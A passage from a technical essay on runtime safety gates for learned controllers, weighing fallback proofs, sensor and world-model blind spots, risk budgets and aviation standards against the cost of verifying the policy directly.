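Better information reduces this distance. If the gate stores the fact that the last command was to coast, the third figure falls from 15.4 to 12.5 metres. When there is a delay, the state therefore has to include commands that have been sent but have not yet reached the brakes.

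Adding a safety margin doesn't always account for sensor error. Suppose a car is going too fast to stop, and a blurred image shows an obstacle that could be on either the left or the right of the road. The car can avoid the obstacle by steering to the opposite side, so both possible states are recoverable, but the gate has to choose before the readings show which one is real. The gate therefore needs a single backup plan that works from every state consistent with its readings. The plan can branch on later readings if they arrive in time.

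### When the gate and the policy share a camera

A sound gate works for every sequence of proposals, so the timing of the policy's mistakes matters only if the gate can make mistakes too. Suppose the policy proposes something dangerous in 1% of situations, and the gate misjudges 1% of situations. If these mistakes are independent, a dangerous action gets through in one situation in 10,000. If they always happen together because of a *common-cause failure*, such as the same camera missing the same obstacle, a dangerous action gets through in one situation in 100.

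The shared component can also be a learned world model, a network that predicts what the robot's actions will lead to. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot approaching an obstacle hidden from view. If the robot's internal state no longer includes the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it. By the time the obstacle reappears, a delay in carrying out commands may leave too little time to stop. A gate that uses the same model would approve the same path, and a separate monitor doesn't solve the problem if it gets its information from the same source. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a runtime monitor is valid only if the representations through which it observes the system are correct.

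Many recent gates work on a *latent*, a short list of numbers into which a trained network, the *encoder*, compresses camera images and other readings. These gates are known as latent safety filters. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove that compression can hide a danger from every possible check. A simple case of their construction has two state variables,

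ẋ₁ = u, ẋ₂ = rx₂

with r greater than zero. The safety margin is 1 − x₁ − x₂, and the encoder keeps only x₁. Suppose both variables start at zero and the controller does nothing. The margin stays at 1 forever. If x₂ starts at 0.1 instead, it grows exponentially and the margin falls without limit. The latent and the actions are identical in both runs, and a model of the latent predicts them perfectly. No function of the latents and actions can therefore tell the runs apart, even if it remembers all of them.

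The same thing happens in a simulated cart that balances a pole, if the encoder keeps the pole's angle and rate of turn but drops the cart's position. Mootz and colleagues started two runs with the pole at the same tilt. One cart was at rest in the middle of a 4-metre track, and the other was 1.5 metres off-centre and moving outwards. The latents matched throughout, but the first cart ran off one end of the track after 9.0 seconds and the second ran off the other end after 1.8 seconds.

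A guarantee is possible if the hidden quantities settle down by themselves. For a barrier function on the latent, the true safety margin then never falls below

−(Lγ/k + D)

Here γ bounds the error in the latent model's predictions, L is the steepness of the barrier function, and k is the rate in the barrier condition. D is the *fibre defect*, the most that true safety can drop between a chosen reference state and another reachable state with the same latent. The designer has to build both margins into the gate's threshold and recheck the barrier condition.

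Mootz and colleagues also trained 60 encoders for the cart, half with an extra penalty for losing its position. On a scale where safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its ends, the penalty cut the median estimate of D from 0.80 to 0.03. The average prediction error was, if anything, higher with the penalty, so a designer couldn't have used it to pick out the better encoders. The estimates come from sampled runs and don't certify any encoder, though all but one of the 60 kept the cart on the track.

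### Measuring what a world model leaves out

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested how much this matters to a working gate. A planner steers a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze with a block placed at random. The camera images show the block, but the ball's position and speed readings don't. The gate checks each action, a series of five pushes, and brakes the ball if it rejects the action. An action counts as dangerous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that follows.

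The comparison covered three designs, all using labels that mark past actions as safe or dangerous. One trained a classifier on the planner's existing latent. Another added the labels to the world model's training, so that planner-style predictions and safety shaped the same latent. The last trained a separate encoder on the labels alone. *Conformal calibration* set each gate's threshold, using the scores of held-out dangerous actions to ensure that a new dangerous action from the same source passes with probability at most 2%.

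| | Planner's latent | Latent trained with labels | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Dangerous actions accepted, block only | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The *overlap* measures how badly a latent mixes safe and dangerous actions. Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latents and actions into cells and measured the share of safe actions whose cell also contained a dangerous one. A gate that makes one decision per cell must reject at least that share of safe actions to block every dangerous action in the data. The real gates can distinguish actions within a cell, so they rejected far fewer safe actions.

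All three gates accepted about 2% of dangerous actions, as intended, but the gate on the planner's latent accepted 15% of those where the block was the danger. This is not visible in the average because most of the dangers came from walls, which can be detected from the ball's position alone. In another test, 600 pairs of scenes differed only in where the block was, so the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The gate on the planner's latent never distinguished the two scenes. It refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, although the encoder's input images included the block. The separate encoder's gate distinguished the scenes in 86% of the pairs.

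Without a gate, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The separate encoder cut these collision rates to 6% and 1%. It can keep information that the world model's encoder discards, but because it uses the same camera, it can't recover anything missing from the image.

The calibration's 2% applies only to dangerous actions drawn from the same source as the calibration data, which were random pushes. A planner doesn't choose at random, and if it tended to pass close to the block, the gate would accept a much larger share of its dangerous proposals. Mootz and colleagues leave for future work the task of extending the calibration to a planner's proposals, and they tested only one maze and one world model.

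### When the predictions are wrong

A model can predict badly even when its latent contains everything relevant. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car entering a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as it did in training. Two existing gates used the learned model's own outputs to detect problems. One compared several networks' predictions, which are supposed to diverge in unfamiliar situations. The other checked whether safety estimates were consistent from one step to the next. But the networks all made similar wrong predictions, and the safety estimates were consistent with the wrong model, so both gates reacted too late and the car crashed.

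Cao and Bansal's gate compares each prediction with the latent inferred from the next observation. When the error grows, the gate widens the radius around its prediction and evaluates safety at the worst state within it. This steered the car away in time. They also ran 480 tests with a robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the gates received images ten frames (about two-thirds of a second) old, theirs rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of three rival gates.

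They describe the method as reactive and claim no formal safety guarantee. Their theorem bounds how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the robot arm, there is at least a 75% chance that the error exceeds the radius in no more than about 45% of steps over a long run, provided that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Prediction errors also cannot reveal a danger like the cart's missing position, because the predictions in that case were perfect.

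### Checking the system against the proved model

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) connects this kind of check to a safety proof. Its method, ModelPlex, starts from a model already proved safe. It derives a formula that compares two successive measurements and holds only if some run of the model could lead from one to the other. The derivation is itself a proof, so while the formula holds, the safety proof covers what the real system has done. The formula uses exact real numbers, which computers only approximate. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes VeriPhy, a tool that turns such formulas into machine code with proofs at every stage.

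Suppose that in the car's model, full braking reduces the speed by 0.8 to 1.2 metres per second every second. If the speedometer were exact, a measured drop from 4 to 3.4 metres per second over one second would contradict the model. But if each reading can be off by 0.1, the true drop could have been 0.8, so the monitor has to accept the measurement.

Now suppose the brakes slow the car at 0.6 metres per second squared, and the car starts braking 10 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second, the limit of what the model allows. Using speed readings alone, the monitor is guaranteed to detect the fault only after three seconds. By then the car is 0.7 metres from the wall and still moving at 2.2 metres per second with its brakes fully on. Immediate detection wouldn't have prevented the crash, because the car needed 13.3 metres to stop with these brakes.

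Mitsch and Platzer prove two theorems about recovery, and the difference between them explains the car's problem. If the monitor rejects a control decision before it reaches the actuators, the fallback can replace that decision and the safety proof still applies. If the monitor finds that the physical system has departed from the model, the fallback would have preserved safety only if it had acted when the departure began, and they write that there is "no way of reverting time". Even this result assumes the system would have followed the model once the fallback took over.

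Designers can prove the fallback under a weaker model, such as brakes of strength 0.6, and switch to it when the monitor raises an alarm. This guarantees safety only if the gate has already restricted the car to states that are recoverable with the weaker brakes, so the car loses the extra freedom that the stronger brakes seemed to offer. Testing the brakes early may restrict the car less. A test 30 metres from the wall can reveal that the brakes are weak while the car still has room to stop.

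### Recoverable with high probability

Gusts and sensor noise often have no known bound, so designers describe them with probabilities. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, call a state viable over T steps if some policy achieves

P(the system stays in the allowed set for T steps) ≥ 1 − δ

In gating terms, the state is recoverable with probability at least 1 − δ over a finite horizon. The horizon is finite because unbounded noise can eventually cause a failure. If the probability of failure at every step is at least some p > 0, whatever the controller does, the probability of surviving n steps is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

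Unlike a deterministic guarantee, a probabilistic one may no longer hold after an acceptable action, because bad luck can lead to a state from which the fallback's chance of recovery is below 1 − δ. A gate that checks only the next action can therefore accept a series of small risks that add up to a large one.

Eisele and colleagues train their gate inside a learned model and make it avoid states where the predictions of several networks differ. In two simulated tasks, it reduced failures during training at least 100-fold compared with established methods. They note that safety carries over to the real environment only as far as the model is accurate. Similar predictions from the networks are imperfect evidence of accuracy, as the slippery car showed.

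### Spending a risk budget

*Stochastic sandboxing* limits the risk of the whole mission instead of a single action. Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo (2019), in *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, choose the largest tolerable probability of failure, ρ. They divide the state space into small cells and compute, before deployment, the fallback with the lowest failure probability for every cell and every number of remaining steps. Suppose the past k steps carried failure risks p₁, …, pₖ, and q is the risk of taking the proposed action and then using the fallback until the mission ends. The gate accepts the proposal if

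(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)(1 − q) ≥ 1 − ρ

The risks of earlier steps still count toward ρ, even though the system survived them. If ρ is 1% and ten past steps each carried a risk of 0.05%, the gate can accept a future risk of only about 0.5%.

Zhong and colleagues state a theorem that the total risk never exceeds ρ, but the proof has a gap. The proof applies the inequality to every path, although the gate enforces it only when accepting a proposal. Suppose ρ is 10%, and the first proposal carries a 5% risk of immediate failure. Otherwise it leads with equal probability to state A, where the fallback never fails, or to state B, where it fails 10% of the time. The total risk would be 9.75% if the fallback took over after this proposal, so the gate accepts it. In A, the rule then lets the policy take a further risk of 5.2%. In B, the gate rejects every proposal, but the 10% risk remains. The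 total risk is therefore 12.2%, which exceeds ρ.

The rule lets the policy use in A some of the budget needed for B. To prevent this, the gate can give each possible next state its own allowance. Each allowance must be at least the fallback's risk in that state, and the probability-weighted sum of the allowances must not exceed the budget. In the example, A's allowance would be about 0.5%.

The gap didn't show in Zhong and colleagues' simulations. They tested one policy that left a room's heater off for six hours and another that switched a traffic light without regard to the traffic. Without a gate, both policies failed in every run. With the gate, the heating system stayed safe in 99.02% of a million runs, against a target of 99%, and the traffic system in 99.958%, against a target of 99.95%. The gate accepted 19% of the heater policy's proposals and 8.5% of the traffic policy's. Each system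 has a single state variable, so 2,000 cells were enough for the heater and 20,000 for the traffic light.

### From one step to a whole deployment

Suppose a designer can show that the probability of failure at any one step is at most 10⁻⁶, and the gate acts ten times a second. An hour contains 36,000 steps, so the probability of at least one failure in that hour is at most

36,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 3.6%

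This sum is valid however the failures are related. After about 28 hours it exceeds 100% and no longer gives any assurance. To meet commercial aviation's standard of one in a billion per flight hour using this sum, the bound per step would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The same arithmetic applies to a fallback that works 99.9% of the time. In 200 independent uses, the probability that it fails at least once is

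1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

If the uses share a cause of failure, such as an icy hill where all 200 cars are braking, the failures may come together. In the extreme case, there is a 0.1% chance that all 200 fail, and otherwise none do. The expected number of failures is 0.2 whether or not they are linked, but linked failures can cause a 200-car pile-up instead of a single crash. Showing with 95% confidence that a fallback works more than 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure.

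A deployment-wide bound therefore has to start with the whole fleet and its lifetime. A thousand cars that each run ten hours a day and make ten decisions per second will make about 130 billion decisions a year. If designers bound the probability of any failure that year by adding up the risk of each decision, they need a bound of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per decision to keep the total below 1%.

They also need to know how often the policy will trigger the fallback. Under a sound gate, this frequency affects performance but not safety. But if each use of the fallback has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, a policy that triggers it twice a year has a 0.2% chance of a failure that year, while one that triggers it 2,000 times has an 86% chance. Retraining the policy can therefore invalidate the bound even if the gate is unchanged, unless the gate enforces a limit on the total risk.

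## How much verification work gating removes and how much it moves

With a gate, designers do not have to prove anything about the learned policy, but they must prove other things. This work should be compared with directly proving that one policy keeps the system in the allowed set forever. That proof also needs a validated model, trustworthy sensors, a controller that responds on time, and a set of states that the system never leaves while the policy is in control.

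| Obligation | Kernel computed offline | One certified fallback | Plan checked online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy proof | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Fallback proof | Added, but the kernel computation supplies it | Added | Moved online |
| Terminal set, or another set the system never leaves | Added: the largest such set | Reduced: a set that suits a simple controller | Reduced: only the states where plans end |
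| Model validation | Added: across the kernel | Added: across the recovery region | Added: along every plan |
| Gate code | Added: a table lookup | Added: a short test and a switch | Added: a simulator and a store for plans |
| Worst-case timing | Reduced to the lookup | Reduced to the test and the fallback | Reduced, if the gate refuses whenever a check runs late |
| Sensing | Unchanged | Unchanged | Added: the gate must also know what lies along the plan |

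Timing is easier to verify with a gate because the gate can treat a late proposal as a refused one, whereas a direct proof has to include the network's response time. Sensing takes about as much work to verify as before for the first two designs because, although the policy may use any camera, the gate's own readings must be as reliable as those a direct proof would have assumed.

Only the policy proof disappears in all three designs, but it is the one designers would have to repeat every time they retrain. The number of rows is therefore a poor measure of the total verification work.

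### When gating costs less

Let M be the cost of validating the model, V the cost of a proof about one version of the policy, F the cost of proving the fallback and its terminal set, and G the cost of proving the gate itself. For n versions of the policy, direct proof costs

M + nV

and gating costs

M + F + G

Gating takes less work when n > (F + G)/V. Suppose V is 6 person-months, F is 10 and G is 8. The two methods then take the same amount of work for three versions, and gating takes less for four or more.

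If nobody can prove the policy, however much work they do, gating is the better choice from the first version, provided that somebody can prove the fallback. But if every new version comes with new hardware, engineers must also redo the model and the fallback proof. Reuse then saves little, and gating takes less work only if F and G together are smaller than V.

The formula leaves out three costs. Validating the model may cost more for a gate, so call that cost M′. Each new version also needs some testing behind the gate, at a cost R, because a gate doesn't show that the policy does its job, and because a fallback that sometimes fails becomes more dangerous if the new policy triggers it more often. Finally, the gate refuses some actions that would have been safe. Call the value lost in this way L per version. Gating now wins when

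n > (F + G + M′ − M)/(V − R − L)

provided that V is larger than R + L. If it isn't, gating never catches up.

In the example, if the model takes 6 more person-months to validate, the break-even point moves from three versions to four. Adding 2 person-months of testing per version moves it to six, and adding lost work worth another 2 per version moves it to 12. These figures are invented, but they show how sensitive the comparison is to effort and losses that recur with each version.

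### How hard it is to prove a policy directly

Some of the best public evidence on V comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for verification tools. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks in which a neural network controls a machine with 2 to 12 state variables. No network has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

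The tools compute a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach. If this set stays within the required limits, the proof is complete. But the set usually also includes states the system can't reach, and this excess can grow each time the network acts, so a tool may fail to prove that a safe controller is safe.

| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
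| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 seconds | All four tools verified it, in about 3 seconds or less |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 seconds | One tool verified it in 33 seconds, another in 58 minutes |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 second | One tool took 67 seconds, another 14 minutes, and a third gave no answer |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 10 seconds | Verified only from a smaller starting set |
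| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 seconds | No tool verified it from the full starting set |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 seconds | Three tools found a violation, in 2 to 7 seconds |

V is low for some of these networks. If a team retrained the quadrotor's controller every night for a year, CORA, the fastest tool on the quadrotor, would need about 3.4 hours of computing in total to check every version, assuming they all verified as easily. With so little computing to save, a gate would be unlikely to save more work than it adds. But the run times exclude expert labour, and the CORA team tuned the tool's settings for every benchmark.

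These proofs also cover much less than a gate is meant to guarantee. The quadrotor proof covers only five seconds of flight, and it assumes that the quadrotor starts level, without rotation, and within a small range of positions and velocities. A third tool, JuliaReach, could prove the result only after its team shrank the range of each of the six uncertain variables by a factor of 100, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. For the cart, CORA's team cut each range to 40% of its original size, which leaves 2.6% of the volume. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second proof has to follow it through 500 decisions.

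V can also change greatly between versions. In a navigation benchmark where a robot has to pass an obstacle and reach a goal, the organisers provide two networks of the same size, one trained in the usual way and one trained on whole sets of states to make it more robust. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second, while JuliaReach could verify only the second. Designers can therefore lower V through training, but if they retrain for performance alone, they may get a network of the same size that their tools can no longer verify.

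Whether the single-pendulum controller passes also depends on the timing assumption. It passes when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds but fails when a tool assumes continuous updates.

Direct verification can expose a bad policy, a benefit that the formula for verification work leaves out. In the airplane benchmark, the tools found starting states from which the controller breaks its limits. A gate could only have overridden that controller, and would have needed a proven way to recover the airplane.

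The competition reused its 2025 benchmarks, and the results hardly changed, except that JuliaReach ran faster. This suggests slow progress on networks that are far smaller than a policy with millions of weights.

### A fallback for the docking spacecraft

The docking benchmark allows V and F to be compared on the same problem. A 12-kilogram spacecraft approaches another one, and its speed s, in metres per second, must never exceed

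0.2 + 2nr

Here r is the distance between the two in metres, and n = 0.001027 is a constant of the orbit. The controller has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Simulations suggest that it keeps the craft within the speed limit, but no tool has proved this for all the starting states. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the limit being nonlinear. The margin is also small at the start, where the craft may already be moving at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403.

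Now consider a fallback that thrusts directly against the motion until the craft is at rest relative to the other one, then holds it there. Orbital effects can raise the speed by at most 3n²r per second. As the craft gets closer, the speed limit itself falls by at most 2ns per second. At the limit, s equals 0.2 + 2nr, so the craft stays within it if it brakes by at least

2n(0.2 + 2nr) + 3n²r = 0.4n + 7n²r

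At 200 metres this is 0.0019 metres per second squared, which takes a thrust of 0.023 newtons. With 0.05 newtons, the fallback can stop the craft from any allowed state within 150 metres before it gets 200 metres away. A thrust of less than 0.01 newtons then holds it still. So every allowed state within 150 metres is recoverable for as long as the fuel lasts, which is all this rule requires.

F is a few lines of algebra here, while the tools cannot yet complete V. The proof does not depend on what the network does, and it covers much more than 40 seconds. However, it assumes that the thrust adjusts continuously, and the gate would need its own proof that the craft cannot break the limit between checks. The rule is also unusually lenient because it restricts only speed. If the craft must avoid a collision and save fuel as well, the fallback has to find a safe coasting path, and F grows.

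### Where the model has to be right

A direct proof needs the model to be accurate only in the states the policy reaches and for the actions it takes there. A gate has to evaluate any action in any state it admits, so M′ can be much larger than M.

Suppose the engineers validate the model of the car by measuring how it responds to each acceleration, in steps of 0.5 metres per second squared, at each speed, in steps of 1 metre per second. A cautious policy never exceeds 3 metres per second and never uses more than half throttle or half braking, so its proof needs measurements at 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. The proof for a gate that lets the car reach 10 metres per second and relies on full braking needs measurements at 10 × 5 = 50, including hard braking at top speed, which the cautious policy never uses.

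The designer can reduce this work by making the gate refuse more actions. With a speed limit of 3 metres per second, the designer has to verify only 15 combinations, but a policy capable of higher speeds can't use them.

The untested combinations are also more likely to matter under a gate, because a policy that learns behind the gate may be rewarded for an action that the model wrongly treats as safe. Engineers avoid this problem when they directly prove a claim about a fixed policy, because they know in advance which actions to validate.

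In another respect, a gate may need less modeling. If the policy steers by camera, a direct proof must describe which images the camera could produce in each state, since the network's output depends on them. Nobody has a good mathematical model of everything a street can look like. A gate that measures distance by radar can ignore the images and needs a model of the radar and the brakes instead. None of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks uses camera images as network input, so they leave out what may be the hardest part of M for many learned policies.

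M′ therefore exceeds M when the policy is cautious and uses simple measurements. M′ may well be smaller than M when the policy's inputs are rich and the gate's are not.

### What aviation asks of the fallback

ASTM International's F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), is an aviation standard for gates. It applies to drones with a "complex function", its term for a component that has not gone through accepted aerospace assurance. The fallback, called a "recovery function", must be "assured", meaning that sufficient evidence shows it meets an acceptable level of rigour. That evidence could include a mathematical proof but doesn't have to.

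The standard defines a "safe state" as one in which the system is within acceptable limits. This corresponds to the allowed set, so an aircraft in a safe state may still be unable to recover. The standard addresses recoverability through *coverage*, the part of the operating domain in which both a monitor and a recovery function are available. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain coverage in *ASTM F3269*, working from a draft of the 2021 revision. At every operating point of the complex function, some monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and trigger a suitable recovery function, and some recovery function must be able to keep the system safe. Where either is missing, the designers must develop it or forbid operation.

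This is nearly the first premise of the argument that gating only moves the work, except that it refers to operating points instead of states. Under the standard, designers also determine the safety limits and the switching threshold during design, although both may vary in flight.

The gate also has to meet an assurance level. Aviation grades functions from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level D, where it would be minor, and higher levels require more rigorous development. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, if the complex function would have needed level A, the components that bound it need level A too. The recovery function may perform less well than the complex function, but it has to work safely everywhere the complex function operates.

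Neogi, Young and Dill (2022), in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, apply the same requirement to the monitor and the action it triggers, and add that the switch must not create a new hazard. In their view, the choice between run-time and design-time assurance depends largely on the cost, duration and uncertainty of the verification work, which the formula is meant to represent.

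Their example is a small drone with five fallbacks: returning to its launch site, landing at a prepared site, landing at an unprepared one, ending the flight at once, and holding its position. A lookup table chooses among them. Designers have to justify the choice, because the fallback that removes the most total risk isn't always the best. If one hazard could kill somebody and another would only reduce safety margins, the designer may do better to choose the fallback that deals with the first, even if another fallback reduces the combined risk more. So every fallback that designers add to enlarge the coverage also adds to G.

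The sensor data also needs checking. In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues study a system that keeps an air taxi away from other aircraft. Most aircraft broadcast their own positions, but a broadcast can be wrong or forged, so aviation rules require a second sensor to confirm the position before the system steers automatically in response to it. The two must agree to within a quarter of a nautical mile in range and 200 feet in altitude, among other conditions, and the system must repeat the comparison every ten seconds. A gate that relied on the broadcasts would need this check even if its fallback were perfect.

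### The case that gating removes work

Reuse is the strongest argument for gating. ASTM lists it among the benefits of the 2021 standard, which lets developers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. The standard also allows parts bought from other industries when their source code is unavailable. Such parts cannot be proved directly, because nobody outside the supplier knows what to prove. The Robotarium has the same problem with every program a stranger submits, and the number of those programs has no upper limit.

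Another argument is that the fallback has a simpler goal. Hobbs and colleagues say that verifying a gate is generally easier than verifying a high-performance controller because the proof can ignore performance. A direct safety proof doesn't have to show that the policy is fast or efficient either, but it does have to cover the behaviour that pursuing performance produces. A taxi's policy changes its actions with the destination, the traffic and the passenger's comfort, and the proof has to account for all of these changes, whereas a braking car does the same thing whatever its destination.

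Small terminal sets reduce verification work even when no simple fallback can recover from everywhere. Mehmood and colleagues note that for nonlinear systems there is no direct way to construct a trusted fallback and its switching rule. But designers can often prove that a controller holds the system near one resting point, using a linear approximation and a cautious estimate of the region where the controller works. If this controller were the only fallback, it would confine the policy to that region, which may be tiny. Checking at run time that each plan ends in that region lets the same proof support a much larger operating area.

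The surroundings can make the fallback even simpler. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center that flies over unpopulated areas. If it crosses the boundary of its permitted area, the gate ends the flight. Because there are no people below, the designers can accept losing the drone. They need to show that it comes down before it reaches a populated area, which is far easier than showing that it can always fly home.

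### The case that gating moves work

Termination and braking are easy to verify because they require almost none of the skill that the task requires. Some systems have no fallback this simple.

Consider a robot that walks on two legs. Treat it as a single mass at a constant height z above level ground, with horizontal position x and speed v. It balances by choosing the point p under its foot where the ground pushes back. With ω = √(g/z), the speed changes at the rate ω²(x − p). Now define

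c = x + v/ω

which changes at the rate

ċ = ω(c − p)

Like the mobile-network cell, this problem has an unstable quantity and a limited push against it. The push is limited because p can't leave the foot. The robot can come to rest without taking a step only if c lies over its foot.

Suppose the mass is 0.9 metres high and directly above the ankle, and the robot is walking at 1.2 metres per second. Then c is 0.36 metres ahead of the ankle. If the toes reach only 0.2 metres ahead, the robot can't stop where it is. Even if it pushes with its toes, c will be 0.64 metres ahead after 0.3 seconds and 1.05 metres ahead after half a second. So the robot has to put its other foot in about the right place within roughly a third of a second, on ground that isn't slippery and won't give way.

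A fallback that can do this already contains much of a walking controller, because it has to keep the robot balanced, swing a leg and judge the footing. It doesn't have to follow a route or save energy, but those may be the easier parts. Hobbs and colleagues list bipedal walking among the applications of run time assurance, so engineers do gate such robots, but that doesn't make the fallback easy to verify. If the robot is light and nobody is nearby, the designer may allow it to fall, which makes the proof much simpler, but the designer can't allow this when the robot is carrying a patient.

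An electricity grid has no resting state while it is supplying customers. Generation has to match demand from moment to moment, or the frequency drifts. If a 50-hertz grid loses 5% of its generating power and its rotating machines store enough energy to supply their full rated output for four seconds, the frequency initially falls at

50 × 0.05/(2 × 4) ≈ 0.31 hertz per second

Without a response, the grid's frequency would drop by one hertz in just over three seconds. Keeping every power station at its present output isn't a safe fallback, because demand changes. Disconnecting customers can stop the fall, but it violates any specification that requires them to have power.

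A fallback that keeps the supply going has to anticipate demand, keep power lines within their limits and hold reserves in case another power station fails. The policy does all of this too, and its only additional goal may be to do it more cheaply. The fallback could be harder to design than the policy, since it must take over from whatever state the policy leaves the grid in.

However, some of this work may already be done. Grid operators had ways to balance supply and demand before anyone proposed a learned policy, so F should include only the new work of showing that those methods can take over in time. Human pilots are another existing fallback. The scope of F3269 allows a human to act as the recovery function, and one of its examples uses the pilot as a second backup behind an automatic one. The designer must then show that the pilot will notice the problem and respond in time.

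Even a fallback as hard to prove as the policy can be worth the cost. If F equals V, and the costs that the first formula left out are negligible, gating wins when

n > 1 + G/V

With V at 6 person-months and G at 8, that happens at the third version. The fallback proof is as large as a policy proof, but designers do it only once. The argument that gating merely moves the work is therefore strongest where the policy rarely changes, or where the fallback is also too hard to prove. This second case may apply today to a robot that walks over rough ground. Gating can still make the robot safer, but it offers no guarantee until someone finds a provable fallback or a plan that the gate can check.

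### The cost of a sound but restrictive gate

L belongs in the formula because comparing gates by proof effort alone would favour one that does almost nothing, like the one that keeps a car parked permanently.

Suppose a car is 100 metres from the wall and approaching it at its top speed of 10 metres per second. If the gate relies on full braking, the policy can keep the car at top speed for 50 metres before braking, and the car stops at the wall after 15 seconds. If the designers have proved only a fallback that brakes at half strength, the car has to start slowing down at once and takes 20 seconds. For a fleet of 1,000 cars that each make 50 such approaches a day, the extra five seconds add about 69 hours of driving a day. The designers can compare that with the cost of proving the full-braking fallback. Spending more on F would reduce L, so choosing the least expensive proof doesn't necessarily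 minimise the total cost of the gate.

Restrictive gates also affect their users. In the 2017 edition of its standard, ASTM told manufacturers to minimise nuisance activations because they undermine confidence in the system and make operations less efficient. It also suggested that repeated activations during one mission could be a sign that the complex function was performing badly. A restrictive gate makes that sign harder to interpret, because even a good policy will often trigger the fallback.

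People who lose confidence in a gate may switch it off. Suppose a sound gate would prevent every crash, but its operators disable it for 5% of the driving time. If crashes would otherwise be spread evenly over time, 5% of them still happen. A less restrictive gate that nobody switches off would prevent more crashes, even if it failed to prevent 2% of them.
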